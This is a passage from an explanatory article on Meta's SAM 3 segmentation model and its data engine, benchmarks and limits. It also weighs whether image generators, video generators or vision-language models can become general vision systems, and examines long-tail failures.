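| 4 | People, now on video | 134,000 (video-phrase pairs) |

The AI verifiers are versions of Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that accepts images, trained on the decisions people had made in the first phase. When judging masks, they agreed with the majority of human annotators 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% for an individual annotator. When checking for missing objects, the rates were 81.1% for the verifiers and 81.8% for an individual annotator.

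The verifiers roughly doubled the engine's output. In a test on pictures of food and drink, an average picture-phrase pair took 50 seconds when people did all the checking and 23 seconds with the verifiers. The time for a phrase that did not match anything in the picture fell from 30 seconds to 6. Such phrases make up 88.5% of the pairs in the dataset, so they account for more than three quarters of the time saved. A phrase that did match something still took 152 seconds, down from 207, because people take a long time to draw good masks.

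Many of the phrases with no match are hard negatives, which an earlier version of SAM 3 wrongly matched to something in the picture. For a picture of a grey Siamese cat, the engine might propose "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and it keeps the phrase if that version outlines the Siamese.

A smaller test version of SAM 3 trained without hard negatives had a recognition score of 0.44. Adding five per picture raised it to 0.62, and thirty raised it to 0.68. The location score barely changed, from 62.4 to 62.8 out of 100. Hard negatives therefore taught the model when to return nothing, but barely improved its ability to find and outline objects that are present. Adding the presence score also raised recognition, but by less, from 0.77 to 0.82, while location fell from 65.4 to 63.4.

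The finished high-quality dataset has 5.2 million images, 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. Meta also made a synthetic dataset of 39 million images and 1.4 billion masks in which AI models did all the labelling and checking.

More training data improved SAM 3, but the first SAM's score had barely changed between 1 million and 11 million images. A simplified SAM 3 scored a cgF1 of 34.0 when its training included 1% of the high-quality dataset, 40.0 with 10% and 45.5 with all of it. The first SAM's plateau was therefore probably a limit of its task and labels rather than of vision models in general. But each gain of about six points took ten times as much data. If the trend held, the next six points would take about 50 million images labelled to the same standard.

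### How SAM 3 compares with other systems and with people

Meta released the model with a benchmark called SA-Co (Segment Anything with Concepts), which contains 207,000 phrases. Its most carefully labelled part, SA-Co/Gold, has about 16,000 images. Three people independently labelled each image-phrase pair in which the phrase might apply to the image.

The strongest earlier system on it was OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector whose boxes SAM turned into masks. A newer competitor, Vision Banana, comes from *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026), which briefly trained Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to answer vision questions by generating images. When asked to segment the skateboards in pure yellow, Vision Banana produces an image whose yellow pixels a program can read as a mask. For SA-Co/Gold, a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,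 filters the queries.

| System | Recognition | Location | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 with AI verifiers | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| Vision Banana with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 56.0 | 47.5 |
| OWLv2 | 0.57 | 42.0 | 24.6 |
| DINO-X | 0.38 | 55.2 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 46.1 | 13.0 |

SAM 3 more than doubled the best earlier score and reached 74% of the human score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that can also produce masks, did poorly mainly because it was often wrong about whether the object was present.

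SAM 3 had an advantage over earlier systems in this comparison because it trained on data from the same engine that produced the test. Only about 7% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold were new to it. In another part of the benchmark, SA-Co/Bronze, 57% of the phrases were new, and SAM 3 still scored 42.6 against 12.5 for the best competitor, though the pictures came from collections that had also supplied training data. Vision Banana did not train on SA-Co, so its 47.5 is in some ways the more impressive result.

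On LVIS, the older test with more than 1,000 categories, SAM 3 reached a mask AP of 48.5 without training on the dataset, according to the paper's results table (the introduction gives 48.8). The best earlier system tested the same way scored 38.5.

SAM 3 comes closest to human performance in crowded scenes, where it scores 61.1 and people score 70.4. The gap is widest on pictures labelled with common but slightly more specific names, such as "bunk bed" or "ballot box", where it scores 42.5 and people score 71.6. SAM 3 apparently has less trouble separating many similar objects than matching objects to their names.

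The results with AI verifiers support this. When Meta's researchers replaced SAM 3's presence score with the judgement of a Llama verifier, its cgF1 rose by 7.2 points. Letting a second verifier discard bad masks added only 1.1. The improvement was largest for phrases that describe attributes, such as "pink rose" for a picture that may show a red one, where the first verifier alone raised the score from 54.2 to 71.1. In crowded scenes, it raised the score only from 60.3 to 61.3. SAM 3 had often outlined the right candidates, but the larger Llama model was better at deciding whether the phrase fitted them.

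Example objects also help. SAM 3's location score on SA-Co/Gold was 66.4 with only a phrase as the prompt, 69.5 with only a box around one matching object, and 74.6 with both. A box alone can be ambiguous, since someone who marks a poodle may want all dogs or only poodles. The phrase resolves that ambiguity, and the box helps when the phrase is unfamiliar. In a simulation of a user who keeps marking errors, three boxes raised cgF1 by 21.6 points over the phrase alone. The score stopped improving after about four boxes, because further examples can't repair a badly drawn mask.

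### When people disagree about a concept

The human score is only 72.8 because people often disagree about what a phrase covers. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a computer accessory, and two people can differ over whether a room is "cozy" or a box is "large". Annotators also have to decide whether a mirror includes its frame, whether "person" includes the person's backpack, and whether a person in a painting counts. In the paper's examples, they disagreed about how many pieces of broccoli were in a picture and whether a vehicle was a Jeep.

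Meta's researchers measured this disagreement on the pairs that three people had labelled. When they compared two of the three people at random, treating one person's masks as the answer and the other's as the prediction, the cgF1 was 55.5. It rose to 76.2 when they compared the two who agreed most. The recognition score also rose, from 0.87 to 0.99, so people disagreed about whether the thing was in the picture as well as where its borders were.

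The human score of 72.8 uses the pair of people who agree best, and SAM 3's score of 54.1 likewise uses whichever of the three people it matches best. The two scores are therefore the ones to compare. Comparing SAM 3's score with the 55.5 for random pairs would wrongly suggest that it is about as good as a person.

A score of 100 is not a realistic target on SA-Co/Gold. If solving vision means saturating the tests, a model would come close on this one with a score somewhere in the seventies. A higher score might only mean that the model had learned the annotators' habits.

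The benchmark also leaves out some of the ambiguity a real user would introduce, because annotators could reject phrases too vague to outline, such as "sunlight". SAM 3 handles ambiguous phrases much as SAM handles ambiguous clicks. It has two alternative sets of scores for the proposed objects, trained by the same lowest-loss rule, and another small network picks the set more likely to be right. This reduced the number of overlapping objects in the output by 15%.

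The researchers trained SAM 3 to return nothing for slurs and for judgements about people that can't be verified from a picture, such as "a smart person".

### Following many objects at once

On video, SAM 3 runs its detector on every frame while a tracker built like SAM 2 carries forward the masklets from earlier frames. It matches detections to overlapping masklets and starts a new masklet for any detection left over. A sheep that wanders into view halfway through the farmer's video therefore gets its own masklet without a new prompt. Meta keeps the two parts separate because the detector has to treat all sheep alike, while the tracker has to tell them apart.

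The detector may briefly label a rock as a sheep, so SAM 3 delays its output by 15 frames, or half a second of ordinary video, and drops any new masklet that matches a detection in fewer than half of those frames. Every 16 frames, it also restarts the tracker from any confident detection that closely overlaps a masklet, so small errors don't build up. On the first test in the table below, these and similar safeguards raised cgF1 from 27.1 to 30.3.

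| Video test | People | SAM 3 | SAM 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-V, videos collected for SAM 2 | 53.1 | 30.3 | 30.5 |
| YouTube videos | 71.2 | 50.8 | 52.9 |
| Smart-glasses recordings | 58.5 | 36.4 | 36.3 |

SAM 3 is further behind people on video than on still images, reaching between 57% and 71% of their score. The video tests are harder for both, since a mask has to fit throughout the clip and not just in one frame.

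SAM 3 was also slow at tracking many objects in video. It processes a single image in 30 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200, a high-end graphics processor, even if the image contains more than 100 matching objects. In video, however, the tracker handled every object separately, so one processor could follow about five objects at close to real time, and 64 objects took eight processors.

On 27 March 2026, Meta released SAM 3.1, which processes up to 16 objects together. Their masks share one stored memory of the scene, and a short list of numbers for each object keeps it distinct from the others. Tracking 128 objects therefore takes 8 passes through the memory instead of 128. The shared memory works because objects in a frame seldom overlap.

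According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), this doubles the speed for a video with a medium number of objects, from 16 to 32 frames per second on one H100 processor. With 128 objects, the paper reports a 5.2-fold speed-up, while the *SAM 3.1* download page gives about sevenfold. With one object, the new method is about 7% slower.

The download page also says that the gain comes without a loss of accuracy. That is broadly true of Meta's own video tests, but SAM 3.1 scored slightly lower than SAM 3 on three of four public benchmarks for finding named objects in video. On the benchmark with the most categories, SAM 3.1 scored 34.3 and SAM 3 scored 36.3.

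### Where short phrases fall short

In an appendix on SAM 3's main limitations, Meta's researchers report that the model has trouble with specialised concepts its training did not cover, such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in unusual kinds of images such as thermal ones. They point out that learning new concepts is inherently harder than outlining unnamed objects in new kinds of images. Edges are still recognisable in a thermal image, but the pixels of a blood sample don't show that a small disc is called a platelet.

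The model can also return accurate masks under the wrong name. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited 2,146 images to make them misleading while preserving each object's outline. For example, they gave a suitcase a giraffe's pattern and moved a teddy bear into a snowy landscape. SAM 3 correctly outlined the bear for the prompt "teddy bear", but it also outlined it with high confidence for "polar bear". Such false acceptances were common across the models tested.

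Some of the other prompts in this test, such as "real airplane" for an airplane-shaped cloud, are arguably unfair to a model built for simple phrases. Liang and colleagues also designed the images to mislead, so the results don't show how often SAM 3 makes this mistake in ordinary photographs. But "polar bear" is an everyday concept, and hard negatives should prevent this kind of error. SAM 3 can therefore miss a camouflaged animal and also accept a polar bear that isn't there.

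SAM 3 is designed to handle a noun with one or two attributes, such as "a hardcover book", but not longer descriptions like Meta's example of "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf". It also can't identify which object in a picture someone would use to steer a horse. Users have to switch modes between finding all matching objects and correcting a single one.

### A language model that writes the prompts

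For such requests, Meta's researchers use a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) to control SAM 3. They call the combination SAM 3 Agent. The language model processes the request and the picture, then sends SAM 3 a short phrase. SAM 3 returns the picture with numbered masks drawn on it. The language model can then inspect the masks one by one, try another phrase, select the masks that match the request, or report that none do.

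In one example, the request was "the stronger Mario", and the picture showed a banner with several pixel-art figures arranged as an equation. The language model first prompted SAM 3 with "stronger Mario" and then "Mario", but SAM 3 returned nothing for either. The third prompt, "pixel character", produced four masks, and the language model chose the correct one. That prompt described what the figure looked like, and the language model supplied the knowledge of who Mario is and which figure counted as stronger.

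ReasonSeg is a benchmark of requests that need this kind of reasoning. SAM 3 Agent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as its language model, reached an average IoU of 77.0 out of 100 on the benchmark's validation set, although neither part had been trained specifically for the task. The best earlier system, which was trained on ReasonSeg, scored 65.0. The result depends heavily on the language model. The agent scored 62.2 with a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 74.6 with a version about ten times larger. Gabeur and colleagues later reached 79.3 by pairing Vision Banana with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

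The language model also adds errors. When asked for a black object that protects from the rain, held by a person in jeans, it correctly sent SAM 3 the phrase "black umbrella" but picked the wrong umbrella from the returned masks. It also adds delay, since difficult requests could take up to 60 steps.

*SAM3-I* (2025) instead extends SAM 3 itself to follow complex instructions, while trying to preserve its ability to find simple concepts. This could avoid the repeated exchanges between two models, but SAM 3 would have to do more of the reasoning that SAM 3 Agent leaves to a much larger language model.

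## The argument that one prompted model can do all of vision

On the day Meta released the first SAM, Jim Fan posted that he believed it was "one of the 'GPT-3 moments' in computer vision". The Decoder made this "the GPT-3 moment" in its headline, which is a larger claim. GPT-3 drew attention because one model did jobs that had each needed a separate program, whereas SAM did one job on many kinds of picture. Getting from there to a general solution for vision takes an argument. People who expect vision to follow language rarely spell it out, but it would have to run something like this:

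1. One prompted model matches specialist models at segmentation, even on unfamiliar images.
2. Other vision tasks can take the same form, so one model can do them too.
3. Performance rises with data and computing power, and developers can supply more of both.
4. The remaining problems are of the same kind as the ones already solved, so more of the same will deal with them.

If all four premises hold, vision is close to a general solution, but the premises support different senses of "solved". Matching the specialists (premise 1) would bring segmentation near saturation, but no other task. Generality depends on premise 2. Premise 3 is a forecast, so it can only support the claim that saturation and generality are coming. Reliability depends on premise 4, because rare failures would have to be fixable by the same methods as common ones. None of the four implies that the information a model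 extracts from images is enough for acting in the world.

Premise 1 holds up fairly well for ordinary photographs but much less well for ultrasound scans and satellite images, on which SAM and its successors often fail without a box prompt or further training. Even on street scenes, a specialist model trained on the test's own dataset does much better. On Cityscapes, where a model must assign every pixel to one of 19 categories, Gabeur and colleagues list an average IoU of 84.2 out of 100 for such a specialist and 65.2 for SAM 3. Some of the difference will come from the specialist learning the dataset's labelling conventions, but probably not all 19 points.

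### Drawing the answer

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A few tasks do reduce to masks. For example, a program can count cars by counting their masks. Depth estimation doesn't, because it needs a distance for every pixel and a mask gives each pixel only a yes or no. SAM's makers called segmentation a "fractional" part of vision. Researchers who want one general model have therefore looked for an output format that can express more kinds of answers. The main candidates are pictures, which image and video generators produce, and text, which vision-language models produce.

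Vision Banana, the tuned image generator that segments by painting objects in a requested colour, can also report distances. For this, Gabeur and colleagues devised a colour code. A surface *d* metres from the camera first gets a value between 0 and 1:

value = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

A cup 1 metre away gets a value of 0.17, a wall at 10 metres gets 0.75, and a tower at 100 metres gets 0.99. The value selects a colour on a path from black to white along the edges of the colour cube, the space of all mixtures of red, green and blue. The first metre takes up 17% of this path, while the metre between 10 and 11 takes up only about 2%. Small differences in distance are therefore clearest near the camera, where a robot's gripper would need them. A program can reverse this mapping to convert the painted colours back into metres. One of the researchers tried this on a phone photograph taken near the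 Kinkaku-ji temple in Kyoto. The colour at one point decoded to 13.71 metres, compared with 12.87 on Google Maps.

Surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, are easier to encode because a direction and a colour each consist of three numbers. Surfaces facing left become pinkish red, those facing up become light green, and those facing the camera become light blue.

Gabeur and colleagues mixed a small share of such examples into the generator's usual training. All the depth examples came from computer-made scenes. The table compares the resulting model with Depth Anything 3, a leading specialist model for depth, by the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

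| Dataset | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NYU (indoor) | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| ETH3D (indoor and outdoor) | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| DIODE (indoor) | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| KITTI (driving) | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.918 |

Vision Banana has a higher average than the specialist only because the DIODE dataset is included. On nuScenes, a second driving dataset, Vision Banana reached 0.643, while another specialist, UniK3D, reached 0.840. A general model has roughly caught up with the specialists at estimating depth, but not yet in driving scenes.

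On Cityscapes, Vision Banana scored 69.9, which beats SAM 3 but falls well short of the specialist trained on that dataset. On two other benchmarks it needed help from a language model, so those results don't strictly come from one model. It needed the help on SA-Co/Gold because Gabeur and colleagues had not tuned it to return an empty picture when the requested object is absent. On ReasonSeg, the language model turned each request into a plain description.

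Gabeur and colleagues point out that generators have an advantage when a prompt is ambiguous. A generator learns the whole range of plausible pictures and draws one of them, so when a prompt could mean either a shirt or the person wearing it, the generator picks one without needing SAM's three outputs and special training rule.

### Asking a video generator to segment

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave instructions to Veo 3, Google's video generator, without tuning it. They reasoned that language models had become general through large-scale training to generate text from the web, and that video generators are trained in much the same way on video.

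To segment a photograph, Veo 3 was given it as the first frame of a video, with an instruction to turn each distinct thing a different flat colour while the background faded to green. The model then generated eight seconds of video that roughly followed the instruction, and a program read the flat colours in one frame as masks. When the background was white instead of green, the average IoU fell from 0.74 to 0.66, possibly because the training videos contain so many green screens.

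The score of 0.74 overstates how well the model would work in practice. Wiedemer and colleagues used 50 easy photographs with one to three large objects, generated ten videos for each, and scored only the best frame. At 24 frames per second, that means comparing 1,920 frames per photograph against the reference masks, which a user wouldn't have. SAM 2 still scored higher. On edge detection, the best of ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialist model. Part of that gap comes from real edges, such as foliage and tyre profiles, that the annotators hadn't traced.

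The researchers also tested Veo 3 more informally on 62 tasks, with 12 videos for each. They took any success as a sign that Veo 3 had the ability, and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it was reliable. A single success is weak evidence, since a model can get a simple task right once by luck. A language model also rewrites the user's prompt before Veo sees it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

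The speed of improvement is better evidence. Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024 and Veo 3 five months later. With ten tries at a five-by-five maze, Veo 2 found a valid path in 14% of cases and Veo 3 in 78%. When the task was to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 2 produced the right number about as often as chance, and Veo 3 did so in up to 93% of cases, again with ten tries. Wiedemer and colleagues predict that video models will replace most specialist vision models once they are cheap and reliable enough. One of the researchers, Robert Geirhos, is the speaker of a 2026 talk called *Vision's LLM Moment*, whose organisers described the hope as "a future where one vision model handles most perception tasks".

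*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of visual reasoning, with six videos for each case, and concluded that the model was "not yet reliable" on its own. Veo 3 could follow short paths but failed on long, branching ones, and when it folded shapes, the parts were often misaligned or passed through each other. Most of these failures involve planning and geometry, so they are evidence against calling video models reasoners more than against a general model for perception.

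Veo 3 missed objects that were tiny or surrounded by clutter, in one case even when the prompt gave the object's position. Video models also struggled to keep the camera still when told to. If the camera moves, the mask no longer lines up with the original image and is of little use.

### What tuning adds

Image generators have the same trouble staying faithful to the input. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, tested generators without any tuning on 11 public benchmarks, with 500 samples from each. Some models redrew the scene instead of marking it. GPT-Image-1, for instance, invented new designs for a set of bottle caps. Others returned a stylised copy of the photograph and ignored the task. The best generators did much better, as these results show:

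| Test | Best untuned generator | Best specialist system |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that need reasoning (average IoU) | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| Objects in paintings (average IoU) | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Objects in manga (average IoU) | 55.9 | 18.0 |
| Described objects in photographs (average IoU) | 70.7 | 76.1 |
| Indoor depth (relative error in %, lower is better) | 11.2 | 4.5 |

The table leaves out two models that had been trained on the task they were tested on. One was a specialist for described objects. The other was the generator Qwen-Edit, which was trained on depth examples and came close to the depth specialists with an error of 5.6%.

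The generators' lead on manga is the most striking result, since few training collections can contain many outlined manga characters. Their lead on reasoning is less secure, because the specialist system they beat was SAM 3 controlled by a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. SAM 3 had scored 77.0 in Meta's own test when the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro controlled it.

None of the untuned generators could estimate surface normals, though some produced maps that looked right but were entirely wrong. Yet Vision Banana, which Google made by lightly tuning one of these generators, has a slightly lower average error on surface normals than the best specialist model. Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the generator already had the ability and that tuning only taught it how to express it. Their results alone don't rule out the possibility that tuning taught the ability itself.

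Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* and rebuilt a video generator for perception. Such a generator normally starts from random noise and removes it step by step, taking 50 steps in Wan 2.1, the open model they used. They instead gave it a clean video, set the noise-level input to zero, and ran it once. The network normally predicts the noise minus the video, so they flipped the sign of its output to make it closer to a video. They then trained the model further, under the name GenCeption, to produce a coloured answer such as a depth map or a mask, depending on the text prompt.

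For most tasks, GenCeption's training data were computer-generated, with 7,500 videos of people at their core, but the model also worked on animals and robots. Its average relative error for depth over three benchmarks was 0.071, compared with 0.096 for Depth Anything 3 and 0.067 for VGGT-Ω, the best specialist. For the depth task, GenCeption trained on 1.2 million frames and VGGT-Ω on about 600 million, but this comparison leaves out the enormous video collection from which Wan had already learned. GenCeption is also about 14 times the size of VGGT-Ω.

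On one benchmark for segmenting whatever a sentence describes in a video, GenCeption scored 75.8, while SAM 3 scored 41.3 alone and 64.5 with a language model to simplify the sentences. But a system built on SAM 2 for this task scored 75.1, so the general model did only about as well as the specialists there. GenCeption's lead on a second benchmark, MeViS, was much larger. However, Wang and colleagues list MeViS among their training data, although they also write that they trained on none of the test benchmarks' training sets.

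The result that fits premise 2 least well came from training on several tasks at once. Outlining people in the foreground improved, while depth estimates mostly got slightly worse. Adding 3D body joint estimation made performance on that task much worse and harmed others, so the published score for joints comes from a separately trained model. Wang and colleagues suspect the output format was the cause, because the model had to return the joints as coordinates rather than as a picture. If they are right, a task can easily be added to the general model only if its output resembles images the generator can already produce.

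### Learning a task from examples

*Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) compares progress in vision with the stages of prompting in language models. Developers had to retrain GPT-1 for each task, as Gabeur and colleagues did with Nano Banana Pro. GPT-2 could attempt some tasks from instructions alone, as Veo 3 can. GPT-3 could also learn a task from examples in the prompt. In November 2026, more than three and a half years after Fan's post, Hochlehnert and colleagues wrote that image and video generation "has not had its 'GPT-3 moment' yet", because earlier methods of learning from visual examples required changes to the model.

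By this standard, SAM was never closely comparable to GPT-3, because no prompt can make it do anything but segment. SAM 3 accepts example objects, but these only specify which objects to outline and can't give it a different task.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tried to reach the missing stage with two unmodified video generators, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. They invented a task that the models could not have met in training, which scrambles a picture's colours by a fixed rule:

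new red = 255 − blue; new green = green; new blue = (red + 128), minus 256 if the sum exceeds 255

The rule changes a pixel with red 200, green 50 and blue 30 to red 225, green 50 and blue 72. When given the rule in words, Omni 1.1 did no better than if it had left the picture unchanged. One solved example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts tested on still images, and four examples reduced it further in 28 of them.

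They also tested four standard tasks, which were surface normals, depth, body pose and following an object through a video. Examples cut the error substantially on all but depth, where the gain was smaller. Much of the benefit came from the first example, which shows the model things that are hard to put into words, such as which colour stands for which direction. For surface normals, a separate check that ignored the choice of directions confirmed this explanation. This gives some support to the view that Vision Banana's tuning mostly taught it a format.

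Additional examples sometimes made the results worse, because the models blended elements of different examples into their answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge that their models "do not yet rival" specialists on these tasks. They argue that the field will never arrive at a unified model if it builds only specialised ones, which is a reason to keep trying but not evidence that generators will succeed. They leave open whether video generators or vision-language models are more promising.

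### Answering in words

A vision-language model can already answer almost any question about a picture, so it is the most obvious candidate for a general model. Its weakness is that it outputs text, which can describe a box with four numbers but is a clumsy way to specify which of a million pixels belong to a dog.

Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, got around this by breaking each task into questions the models could answer. For SAM's task, in which a point marks an object, they divided the picture into small patches of similar colour and started from the patch under the point. They asked the model which neighbouring patches belonged to the same object, merged those, and repeated the question until there were no more to add. For depth, they asked which of two patches was farther away and built a depth map from many such comparisons.

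This procedure lowers the scores by itself, because a patch can straddle two objects. The researchers therefore put the specialists through it as well:

| Task | GPT-4o | Specialist | Specialist with the same procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AP) | 31.9 | 80.2 | 51.5 |
| Semantic segmentation (average IoU) | 44.9 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Outlining from a point (average IoU) | 59.1 | 80.1 | 72.3 |
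| Depth (correlation with the truth) | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Surface normals, left to right (correlation) | −0.14 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Ramachandran and colleagues call the models "respectable generalists" that fall short of the specialists at every task. SAM was the specialist for outlining an object from a point. The procedure accounts for more than half of GPT-4o's deficit in detection, but little of its deficit in semantic segmentation. The models were weakest at geometry. A negative correlation means that GPT-4o tended to confuse surfaces facing left with surfaces facing right, as did several other models.

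The study covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and several generations of models have followed. Even within the study, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did better than GPT-4o at geometric tasks.

In late 2026 the leading models score much higher on everyday tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon averages 89.4% over the five tasks in Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026), which include counting and reading text. The best models score about 92% to 93% on Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026). On Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra has an AP of 84.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.50, compared with 60.6 for GPT-4o in the earlier study. The two tests use different images, so these scores don't measure the improvement exactly, and they don't show how far the newer models still are from the best detectors.

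Vision-language models still have trouble producing precise outlines. Roboflow (2026) advises customers that such a model makes "an expensive, imprecise segmenter" and recommends the SAM family for masks. The advice suits Roboflow's business, but its detection results do show that these models are slow. Roboflow lists running times of 14 seconds for GPT-6.1 Terra and 24 seconds for Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning effort, while SAM 3 needs 30 milliseconds per image on a high-end processor.

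### Right once, or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, gives the best picture of how reliable these models have become. Its questions form 136 families of four. In one family, the model counts certain objects, and the four versions change details of the picture or the wording but not the logic. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the paper estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

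The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed this stricter test in 86% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing in 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try and passed in 80.5% of families.

Pictures accompanied 58% of the questions, but errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so picture questions produced at least about twice as many errors per question as text questions. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). More than half of the counting errors were off by one. An AI model assigned these causes, but its labels matched a second model's in 84% of cases, and the second model classed 72% of the errors as perceptual.

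The human results don't support the conclusion that machines are far less dependable than people. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the original question in each family, and 90.8% of the answers were right. If people's mistakes were random, someone answering four such questions would get them all right only about 68% of the time.

People and models have difficulty with different tasks. Before the researchers removed the questions that people often got wrong, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on arithmetic and rule-following (76%). The models showed the opposite pattern. People who check a model's work will therefore tend to be surprised by its mistakes, because many involve things that people can see at a glance.

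Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, so their results are better evidence of which kinds of error remain than of how common errors are in ordinary use.

### Whether scaling will remove the remaining errors

Premise 3 looks stronger for generators than it did for SAM, which barely improved when trained on ten times as many images. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of Wan, with 1.3 billion and 14 billion weights, on the same depth data. The average error was 0.094 for the smaller version and 0.071 for the larger. They also retrained networks that had first learned from video by filling in hidden parts or predicting features, and these did worse than the smaller Wan. This second comparison is only suggestive, because the networks differ in size and in the videos they learned from. Wang and colleagues call their evidence on scaling preliminary.

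Generators also have more training data available, because they learn mostly from captioned pictures and videos, which are abundant on the web, and need few masks or measured distances.

Extra computing power at the time of answering helped less with vision than with arithmetic and rule-following when Kelly and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Carbon. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families it got entirely right from 55% to 98% in arithmetic and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. If a model has misread a picture, it can spend a long time reasoning from that mistake.

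New models have improved much faster. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got 74% of the vision families entirely right, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra got 90%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 31% in version 5.1 to 62% in version 5.2. These gains suggest that progress in visual perception hasn't stalled, but they don't confirm premise 3, because the comparison doesn't show whether they came from more data, more computing power or better methods.

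Premise 4 is that the remaining failures are more of the same, and Kelly and colleagues' results give evidence both for and against it. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would remove many of those errors. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which repetition can't fix. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although they had little trouble with the other three versions. Models from three companies share some weakness on that picture, and nobody can tell from the score whether the next round of training will remove it.

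### SAM's route and the alternative

Developing SAM meant choosing one task, building a network for it, and producing more than a billion labels. For building a model that does many visual tasks, the evidence since 2023 favours training a model on very broad data to generate pictures, video or text, then teaching it output formats with a modest number of examples. Vision Banana and GenCeption estimate depth and surface normals about as well as specialist models do, while none of SAM's descendants does either without another model or further training. SAM 3 moved partly towards this approach, since its ability to match names to objects depends on encoders already trained on billions of captioned pictures.

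SAM's approach still has considerable advantages for producing masks. SAM 3 scores higher than Vision Banana on SA-Co/Gold, though perhaps partly because of its training data, and it takes far less compute to run. Di and colleagues found that even the strongest generators were ten to a thousand times slower than specialist models. On the same type of processor, an older Depth Anything model processed 828 images a minute, while Qwen-Edit processed 1.5.

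The two routes also supply each other with training data. Gabeur and colleagues took the labels for Vision Banana's segmentation examples from Google's own models, so a general model learned its format partly from the output of earlier ones. Roboflow describes the reverse, in which a large general model labels the pictures used to train a small specialist, which a company then installs. As long as that specialist is hundreds of times faster, a factory has little reason to replace it, even with a general model that performs just as well.

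## The long tail: rare categories and rare scenes

A factory's specialist model only has to recognise the parts on one production line, whereas a model meant for all of vision will also be used on things its developers never thought to test.

Researchers often describe how common things are with Zipf's law, under which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose that all the objects in the world's photographs fall into 10,000 categories that follow this law:

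share of the category ranked k = (1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000)

The sum in the denominator is about 9.79, and its first 100 terms total about 5.19. The 100 most common categories therefore make up 5.19/9.79, or about 53%, of all objects. The other 9,900 make up about 47%, although each accounts for only one object in 21,000 on average.

Critics of the claim that vision is nearly solved argue that average scores hide failures on cases that are individually rare but collectively common. In the example, a model that fails on the rarest 1,000 categories and gets everything else right still scores 98.9% over all objects. But it will get something wrong in about one in five photographs that each show 20 randomly chosen objects. Real frequencies won't match these numbers exactly. Averaging the score over categories, as on LVIS, would reveal the problem, while testing on COCO's 80 everyday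 categories would not.

### Four kinds of rarity

People use "long tail" for several different problems. A category can be rare, such as astrolabes in holiday photographs. Categories can be hard to tell apart even if they are common, such as two similar species of gull. Common things can appear in a rare combination, such as a sofa on a motorway. A user can also have a specialised term for a common thing. For example, a radiologist may label the finger joint nearest the tip "DIP".

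These problems need different solutions. Pictures of astrolabes would help a model recognise astrolabes, but it could not learn what "DIP" means from unlabelled X-rays, however many it was trained on.

### Outlining a rare object

The original SAM did surprisingly well on rare categories when it didn't have to name the objects. Meta's researchers compared it with a detector trained on LVIS, where a category counts as rare if it appears in at most ten training photographs. They let each model propose up to 1,000 masks per photograph and measured average recall, the share of reference objects found.

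| LVIS objects | Detector trained on LVIS | SAM | SAM limited to one mask per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent categories | 63.1 | 59.1 | 54.7 |
| Common categories | 63.3 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Rare categories | 58.3 | 65.8 | 62.0 |
| Small objects | 51.7 | 45.5 | 42.8 |
| All objects | 63.0 | 59.3 | 54.9 |

The detector did worse on rare categories, for which it had few training examples. SAM had not trained on LVIS, yet it beat the detector on these categories even when limited to one mask per click. SAM did worse than the detector on frequent categories, where the detector had many examples from which to learn the annotators' habits.

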